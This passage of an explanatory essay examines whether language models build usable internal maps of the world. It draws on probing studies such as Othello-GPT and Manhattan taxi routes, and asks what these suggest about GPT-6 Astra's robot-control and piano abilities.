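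The finished program could also play some music it had not practised, with mixed results. It scored 0.903 on a C major scale, which uses only white keys, but 0.556 on a D major scale, which needs two black ones. On an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, GPT-6 Astra reached only 0.599 after 150 runs. Improving a program by testing it also worked for the piano, but the resulting skill was fairly narrow.

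Developers were already using reinforcement learning on computer tasks before GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot fully explain the difference between the models. The amount of this training, the variety of tasks or the model it started from may have changed. OpenAI has published too little about either model's training to show which of these changed.

### Maps inside language models

All these explanations assume that a network trained on one kind of material can learn things useful for another. Researchers have looked for such knowledge in networks whose internal activity they can inspect.

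The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The training data contained only the names of squares, such as "E3", without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 times.

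To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained a probe, a second, much smaller network that takes the first one's internal activity as input and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. The probe was wrong for only 1.7 percent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later showed that an even simpler probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

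Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for geography in Meta's Llama 2 models, which had trained on text. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the internal activity h for each one. A linear probe then estimated latitude and longitude as

ŷ = Wh + b,

where the researchers chose the numbers in W and b to fit some of the places and tested them on the rest. For the largest model, the probe accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in location. When they left a whole country or region out of the fitting, however, the probe tended to get its direction right but not its exact position.

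A robot looking for a plate needs to relate words to the space around it, which knowing the location of Paris does not help it do. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested something closer to this ability. They represented a small world as a grid of characters and gave GPT-3 a few examples labelled with words such as "left". They then asked for directions that the examples had not covered, and the largest model often gave the right ones.

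Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole world, so that every direction word had a new meaning but the relations between directions stayed the same. GPT-3 still did fairly well, but it did worse when they assigned the words at random, which suggests it was using the relations it had learned from text. This supports Harnad's idea that a few words tied to the senses can give meaning to many others. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on a physical version of the problem by reversing its axes.

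### Where the maps break down

Other experiments have found networks that predict very well without a consistent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and could usually find a route between two points.

The researchers then tested whether the networks' predictions fitted any possible street map. If routes a and b end at the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, then for every further series of turns s,

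a followed by s is legal exactly when b followed by s is legal.

A network with a correct map should therefore treat the two routes alike from that point on, and treat routes to different intersections differently. The taxi networks often failed these tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it contained impossible streets, some passing over others. Forcing a wrong turn about 1 percent of the time reduced one network's success rate from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds.

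A network trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better than one trained only on efficient routes. In Othello, a network trained on random games passed more of the tests than one trained on tournament games. Varied experience, including poor moves, seems to produce a better map. Reinforcement learning gives a model that sort of experience because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

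Vafa and colleagues (2025) then studied planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Their network predicted a planet's next position very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the force on the planet, it did not recover Newton's law, under which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. The formula that best fit its force predictions was wrong and differed from one group of solar systems to another. Several large language models of the time also failed to recover the law from examples.

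These failures matter less when a robot can correct its errors as it moves. The taxi network never saw the street, so an error in its map could spoil the rest of the journey. GPT-6 Astra gets a new image after each movement, so it can reach a plate knowing only roughly where the plate is, as long as each correction brings the gripper closer. Inserting a plug leaves much less room for error, and if the model is wrong about how the plug will behave on contact, each correction may be as bad as the last.

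### Why a readable map may go unused

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activity, but not that the network uses it to choose what to do. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the plate's position affects only h₂. A probe could read the position from h₂ perfectly, but if the model computes its next movement from h₁ alone, it will send the gripper to the same place wherever the plate is.

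A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from scattered clues. One way to check whether the network uses the information is to change its activity and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The Othello researchers altered the activity so that the probe would report a disc of the other colour. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for some boards that could not arise in a real game. This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the board representation influences the choice of move.

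Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI has not released its weights. The nearest substitute is to change the model's inputs and observe its commands. If the model is acting on what it sees, moving the plate or mirroring the image should change the next command in a predictable way.

The model's notes in ARC-AGI-3 are another substitute. Under the stricter harness, the model had to select what to write down and carry forward, and it still scored 62.7 percent. Its written description of each game therefore probably guided its play. Researchers could test this by altering a note and checking whether the next move changes.

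However, in earlier robot tests by Berman and colleagues, the models received distances from both the depth maps and the cursor but made good use only of the cursor.

### Text, broad training or an unknown cause

GPT-6 Astra's success could support three different conclusions, and each would give forecasters a different way to predict abilities that nobody trained for.

The boldest conclusion is that text alone teaches physical skill. The evidence does not support it, because GPT-6 Astra also trained on images, audio and video, and the similar GPT-5.5 failed. Kwon and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 comes closest to a test. The model planned gripper paths from written object positions and succeeded 57 percent of the time in simulation, but it had trained on images too. If the conclusion were true, forecasters could expect models to learn almost any skill that people have described thoroughly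 in writing, from plastering a wall to changing a tyre.

A second conclusion is that broad training on images, code and computer tasks teaches a model spatial reasoning and a habit of correcting mistakes, which it can reuse with a robot. This fits the evidence best because it explains why several companies' models improved within months of one another, and why those models remain poor at precise contact and quick reactions, which their other work rarely requires. Forecasters could then break an untested job into parts, such as locating objects, estimating distances and noticing errors, and test a model on each part without a robot. They should expect progress first in jobs where the robot can wait and try again.

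The third possibility is that one model, or a small group of recent models, can control robots for reasons that nobody outside the companies yet knows. This requires the fewest assumptions, but it is also the least useful for forecasting. Forecasters could have predicted almost nothing about GPT-6 Astra's score on RoboDojo from GPT-5.5's, so a poor result from one model would be weak evidence about the next. Developers would have to test each new model on robots, in more than one harness, even if they had not tried to improve its robot control.

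Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon told Shao that OpenAI's reorganisation suggests it sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". That view assumes the second conclusion, which OpenAI is better placed than anyone to test. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so OpenAI could connect the copies from before and after reinforcement learning to the same simulated arm. If the later copy did much better, that would suggest the improvement came from practice at acting and checking. If the earlier copy already did well, images, 3D files or robot data would be more likely causes. Training smaller models with and without each kind of material could then show which of these matters, much as researchers have compared robot policies that start from web-trained and random weights.
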